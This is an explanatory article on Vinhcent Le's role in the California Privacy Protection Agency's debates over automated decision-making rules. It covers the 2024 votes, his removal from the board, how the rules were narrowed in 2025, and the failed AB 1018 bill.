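Le was more willing to make fine distinctions when de la Torre asked about spreadsheets. The draft excluded them unless a company used one to get around the rules, for instance by using formulas to decide whom to fire. De la Torre said she graded her students with a formula that weighted the grade 70% and participation 30%. Le told her that this wouldn't count, but that someone could build a whole machine learning system in Excel. He said he had worked on a similar list of exceptions in legislation, some of which had passed. He didn't name a bill, but the governor had signed AB 302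 the previous October, so his remark is some evidence that he helped with its wording.

### De la Torre's objections

De la Torre, who was about to leave the board, opposed moving the ADMT and risk-assessment drafts forward because she was worried about a lawsuit. Law firms had repeatedly told the board that the rules went beyond its authority, and she thought they would be hard to defend if Mactaggart, who had written the law, voted against them. She wanted a two-month delay, a new subcommittee that included Mactaggart, and all five votes in favor.

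Le answered that every member's vote was equal, and that the board might lose his if it changed the scope to satisfy Mactaggart. Jeffrey Worthe, another member, thought unanimity would matter at the final vote but wasn't needed just to ask for comments. Mactaggart himself said he didn't think he was "that special". Le also said, in case a court ever read the transcript, that he believed the rules were within the law and that many of the groups saying otherwise had a vested interest.

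Her other objections were about the rules themselves and the work involved:

- She feared that the draft conflicted with Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI, and wanted his office to comment first. Le, who had worked with the governor's office on carrying out the order, replied that it was mainly about how state agencies use AI, while the rules covered businesses. Laird said the agency had briefed the governor's office on the draft but had received no comments.
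- She thought notices might become so common that people would stop reading them, as she had with California's warning labels about harmful substances.
- She distinguished "thinking with data" from "acting with data", and worried that letting people keep their information out of AI training could make systems more biased. Le had supported this opt-out but said he wasn't "wedded to it". One person leaving a dataset would hardly matter, he said, but millions might make a system less accurate, especially if they came mostly from one demographic group.
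- She didn't want staff to prepare a large package of legal paperwork that the board might then make them redo.

Her best point was about training data. Le's case for race-aware algorithms depends on good data about the groups a system might harm, so an opt-out could work against him. He took the point seriously and wanted public comment on it.

Le got one change to the drafts before the vote. Companies would have to send the agency a short version of each risk assessment, and he wanted that version to list their safeguards so that outsiders could see whether a company had tested its system. All five members accepted the change, though Mactaggart remarked that the rules were going to change a lot anyway. Le then moved to send the drafts forward. He, Urban and Worthe had said they would support the motion, while Mactaggart and de la Torre had said they would not.

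### The November vote

Laird had hoped to bring the finished package back in July. The transcript of the July 16, 2024, meeting lists Le and a new member, Drew Liebert, as present, but not de la Torre (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024). The board did not decide to begin formal rulemaking until November 8, when Urban, Le, Liebert, Mactaggart and Worthe were present, according to that meeting's transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024).

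The package now covered insurance as well as cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making technology, according to Mondaq's *Fasten Your Seatbelts*. Metaverse Law reported that nearly 45 people commented. Critics said the rules went beyond the law, while the agency disclosed that someone had sued it for failing to issue opt-out rules for automated decisions.

Mactaggart still thought the draft was far too broad. He said ADMT would exclude an ordinary spreadsheet but include regression analysis, a common statistical method for estimating how one thing depends on others. He also objected to letting people opt out of contextual ads, which depend on the page someone is reading, not a profile of the reader. He warned that the rules would "break the Internet" and suggested deleting two articles of the draft, including the one on risk assessments, according to Consumer Watchdog's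 *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions*.

This time Le partly agreed with him. "I don't want risk assessments for a Booking.com reservation," he said, as Consumer Watchdog reported, and he wanted to reserve opt-outs for important things. Under the March draft, a travel site would have needed a risk assessment just for profiling its customers to target ads.

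This remark is consistent with his worry in March that the rules were too weak. He was asking then how much a human has to do before software stops counting as the decision-maker, whereas in November he was asking which decisions are worth regulating at all. Someone can consistently want strict rules for a hiring score, even when a manager signs off on it, and no rules for a hotel booking. His emphasis did change, though, since he had spent most of the March debate defending the draft's breadth.

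Le supported the draft rules without requiring that they be narrowed. The board voted 4 to 1 to begin formal rulemaking, and *California privacy regulator advances automated decision-making rules* (Miller, 2024) identifies Mactaggart as the only member opposed, which means Le voted yes. In March, Le had described a strategy of publishing a broad draft and cutting it after hearing from the public. The board narrowed the rules in 2025, but Le was no longer a member. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) list of members for the April 4 meeting includes Brandie Nonnecke but not Le.

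## Why did he leave the board, and what has he done since?

Le lost his seat because Robert Rivas, who had succeeded Anthony Rendon as Speaker of the Assembly in 2023, gave it to someone else. Rivas doesn't appear to have said why, and Le doesn't appear to have commented publicly.

Le left the board in early 2025. He attended its January 27 meeting in San Francisco, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. The board spent most of that day in closed session, discussing litigation and a replacement for Ashkan Soltani, who had left as executive director. On March 6 the chair, Jennifer Urban, welcomed Brandie Nonnecke, who was "taking over for Vinhcent Le", according to the agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). Nonnecke was the founding director of the CITRIS Policy Lab, a technology policy center at UC Berkeley. Urban described Nonnecke's qualifications but didn't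 say why Le had left. CITRIS's announcement, *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*, quotes Nonnecke thanking Rivas and doesn't mention Le.

Rivas didn't need a reason, because board members serve "at the pleasure of their appointing authority", for at most eight consecutive years, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Le had served almost four years. Rivas may simply have wanted his own appointee in the seat, though if so, he had waited more than a year and a half to choose one.

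### Did lobbyists get him removed?

Two advocacy groups have suggested a worse explanation for his departure. Angel Lin, the Greenlining fellow who disputed the state's empty inventory of high-risk systems, wrote that tech lobbyists "made some calls" and that Le was then "dumped" from the board almost overnight. Lin doesn't say who called whom, or how she knows. Le used to work at Greenlining, so people there may have heard what happened, but they also have a reason to take his side.

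Her timeline is also partly wrong. She says the board had settled on a draft that satisfied nearly everyone before tech executives noticed it, but Alastair Mactaggart had voted against that draft in November 2024, and business groups had been filing comments for years.

In a CalMatters guest commentary, *California's battle over data privacy and algorithm protections reaches a crossroads*, Justin Kloczko of Consumer Watchdog called Le's departure a "very questionable dismissal" but gave no evidence about the reason. *California regulator weakens AI rules*, a CalMatters news story that Jefferson Public Radio ran, is more independent. It describes Le and Soltani as two departing leaders "seen as pro-consumer" but doesn't explain why Le left.

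The timing does look suspicious. Rivas replaced a member who had worked on the rules for more than three years, within a few weeks of the end of public comment on February 19. But his choices of successor don't fit the lobbying theory very well. Nonnecke publicly worried that the narrower rules might let industry grade itself. In December 2025 Rivas gave the seat to Nicole Ozer, who, according to CalPrivacy, had founded the technology and civil liberties program at the ACLU of Northern California and worked there for more than 20 years. CalPrivacy announced her appointment on January 12, 2026, in *Assembly Speaker's Office Appoints Nicole Ozer to the CPPA Board*, and The Record confirmed that she was replacing Nonnecke. By then the rules were final, so a privacy advocate in the seat would be less of a threat to industry than Le might have been in early 2025. The theory remains possible, but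 nobody has published evidence for it.

### How the rules shrank

When the board met on April 4, it had 630 public comments totaling 1,664 pages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Mactaggart said the comments gave opponents "the very explicit blueprints" for challenging the rules in court. He wanted staff to report on six legal weaknesses, including whether risk assessments and notices amounted to compelled speech. The board didn't vote on his request because of concerns about legal privilege, but staff agreed to advise it on the free-speech questions. Mactaggart warned that if the agency passed these rules, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025).

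Staff brought the board three alternative definitions of ADMT. The broadest would have covered software that merely assisted a human decision with a material effect on someone, and the narrowest only software that made decisions without human oversight. The board chose wording in between, which covers software that substantially replaces human decision-making. Staff had meant that wording to align with Colorado's AI law.

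The board also told staff to shorten the list of significant decisions and narrow the rules on using personal information to train these systems. Staff were to drop the phrase "access to", which Le had agreed in 2024 might be too broad. Companies would send the agency only six key pieces of information about each risk assessment, and the full document if regulators asked for it. Le had wanted these summaries to show outsiders a company's safeguards. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* reported that the final rules don't require companies to publish their assessments.

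The board also faced a deadline. If it didn't adopt rules by November 2025, a heavily revised draft would need a new public notice, a new economic analysis and another 45 days of comment, which Urban wanted to avoid.

Later in April, nearly 30 unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups urged the agency to keep going. About a week after their letter, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to support the rollback. He said the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", Jefferson Public Radio reported. He also warned of "significant unintended consequences" and large costs, in a passage quoted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

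The board unanimously approved the narrower draft at its May 1 meeting and reopened public comment until June 2. Staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year compliance costs by 83%, from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

Seventy groups and individuals sent in another 575 pages of comments, but staff recommended no further changes. On July 24 the board adopted the package 5 to 0. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved it in September. It took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies have until 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements.

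By July the agency also had ten-year estimates. Estimated costs had fallen from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, against benefits of $282 billion, according to the IAPP. Most of the benefits were supposed to come from cybersecurity audits and risk assessments reducing crime. The industry group TechNet thought the benefits figure was inflated, but even if it is right, it is little help in judging whether the rules on automated decisions are worth their cost.

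### The claims reviewer

At the July meeting, TechEquity cited a news report about the insurer Cigna as an example of what the new definition might miss. According to the report, Cigna had software analyze claims and doctors sign off on the results. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and denied more than 300,000. TechEquity feared that insurers could escape the rules by pointing to the doctor's sign-off.

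Under the draft Le debated in March 2024, this software would almost certainly have counted as ADMT, because it only had to be a key factor in the human's decision. A doctor who approves a recommendation in a second relies on little else.

The final rules cover software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which is broader than the full replacement Consumer Watchdog worried would be required. For human review to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A doctor may well meet the first and last conditions, but nobody can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so the review fails the second and the software should still count as ADMT.

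The harder case is a doctor who spends two minutes on each claim, opens the file and agrees with the software 98% of the time. She could pass all three tests even if the software is deciding nearly everything. The hiring manager in the 2024 debate who followed a score nine times out of ten could pass them too. If she reads the résumés first, her employer can now argue that the rules don't cover the score. Le's four-fifths rule of thumb would have flagged both the doctor and the manager.

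An insurer might also avoid the rules because the board removed insurance from the list of significant decisions. Health care is still on the list, so a patient could argue that refusing to pay for treatment amounts to denying care. The insurer could answer that paying claims is insurance.

The board also removed criminal justice and essential goods from the list. Lending, housing, education, employment and health care remain.

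The cut to the advertising rules is narrower than some critics suggest. Behavioral advertising no longer triggers a risk assessment by itself, but a company must still do one if it sells or shares personal information. Under the CCPA, "sharing" means passing information to others to target ads using people's activity across different businesses. The cut mainly benefits companies that profile their own customers for their own ads. Le had already said he didn't want risk assessments for a hotel booking, so he might well have accepted part of this cut.

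Urban defended the final rules as strong, reasonable and clear. Drew Liebert, another board member, called them balanced and told privacy groups that this was "the beginning of the effort". Even Mactaggart said "nothing is written in stone" and that the board could revisit anything that proved unworkable. Consumer Watchdog acknowledged that Californians would have more protection than people in most states.

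Critics thought the board had conceded too much. John Davisson of EPIC said it had left the risk-assessment rules "hollowed out in troubling ways", and that they no longer served the law's aim of restricting or stopping unduly risky uses of data. Ivan Fernández of the California Federation of Labor Unions worried that workers' bosses could hand decisions to software with little oversight. TechNet, by contrast, objected that even the reduced rules were too broad for a privacy agency.

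The critics are right that the rules protect fewer people than the 2024 draft would have. The board's best answer is that a narrower rule in force is worth more than a broad one delayed by lawsuits. Whether that is a good answer depends on how likely the board was to lose a lawsuit over the earlier draft, which is hard to judge because no court has considered it.

### Would he have made a difference?

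Lin and Kloczko both present Le's removal as part of how industry got weaker rules. But his vote alone would not have changed the result, because the board would still have approved the rules 4 to 1 if he had stayed and voted no in May and July.

Le's absence also can't explain why the other members changed their positions. Urban, Liebert and Jeffrey Worthe joined him in advancing the broad draft in November 2024, but voted for the narrow version in 2025. By then they faced a huge number of comments, a threat of lawsuits, a November deadline and pressure from legislators. The governor's letter probably mattered too, since he can replace his own appointees, including Urban, as freely as Rivas replaced Le. But the letter came after the April meeting, when the board had already agreed to many of the cuts.

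Kloczko also pointed to the new executive director, Tom Kemp, whom he described as a tech entrepreneur. But Kemp had advised the campaign for Proposition 24 and was a leading advocate for stronger privacy laws, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), so his arrival is weak evidence of an industry takeover. He started on April 1, three days before the board met to discuss the cuts.

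Still, a member can do more than vote. Le knew the drafts better than almost anyone on the board, and in April he could have argued for the broadest of the three definitions or for a test based on how often people follow the software. Nonnecke had been a member for only a month. In May she objected that companies might end up "writing the exam by which they're graded", but she voted for the draft. Le might have saved a provision or two, but it's much less likely that he could have saved the 2024 draft. By November he was no longer defending all of it.

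His removal may also have been a warning to the other members, who could lose their seats in the same way, but none of them has described it as one.

### TechEquity and AB 1018

Le became vice president of AI policy at TechEquity, which works on housing, labor and what it calls "People-First AI". He had the title by May 2025, but his IAPP profile doesn't include a start date. The profile is also too old to confirm that he still holds the job in late 2026, though there is no sign that he has left.

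State law limits what he can do there. For two years after leaving the board, a former member can't take pay to represent anyone before the agency in order to influence a pending matter, according to another section of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. For Le that period ends in early 2027. TechEquity told the board in July 2025 that the rules had become "weaker and weaker". Le had made similar arguments as a member, but because of this restriction it would be a mistake to treat the statement as his testimony.

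The restriction doesn't cover bills in the legislature. TechEquity's affiliate, TechEquity Action, sponsored a large one, AB 1018, with the California branch of the Service Employees International Union, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers to check software for bias if companies used it for important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and finance. People would have had the right to know about the software, opt out, correct their information and appeal the result. This was close to what Le had wanted from the privacy agency, but it also put a duty on the companies that build the tools.

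The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 on June 2, 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 2 in July, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. In a June letter, CalChamber (2025) complained that the bill was meant for high-risk systems but also covered lower-risk uses and would burden businesses of every size. Mactaggart had raised much the same objection to the agency's draft.

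In September, Bauer-Kahan held the bill back just before the legislature adjourned. Tech industry concerns helped stop it, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). She called the delay a pause, "not a retreat", in the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025).

She revived it in August 2026 in a much narrower form, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). An amendment on August 21 added an exemption tied to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Because HIPAA covers health insurers, the exemption may have put Cigna's claims reviews beyond this bill too. AB 1018 still missed the end-of-session deadline in the Senate and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)*.

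Le probably worked on the bill, given his job, but nothing public shows that he drafted the text or testified for it. When Bauer-Kahan paused the bill, TechEquity's statement came from Samantha Gordon, its chief advocacy officer.

Business groups, lawmakers and the governor told the privacy agency in 2025 that broad AI rules were the legislature's job. AB 1018 failed, and the legislature has not passed the broader protections that Le's new employer wanted. The agency's narrowed rules still apply.
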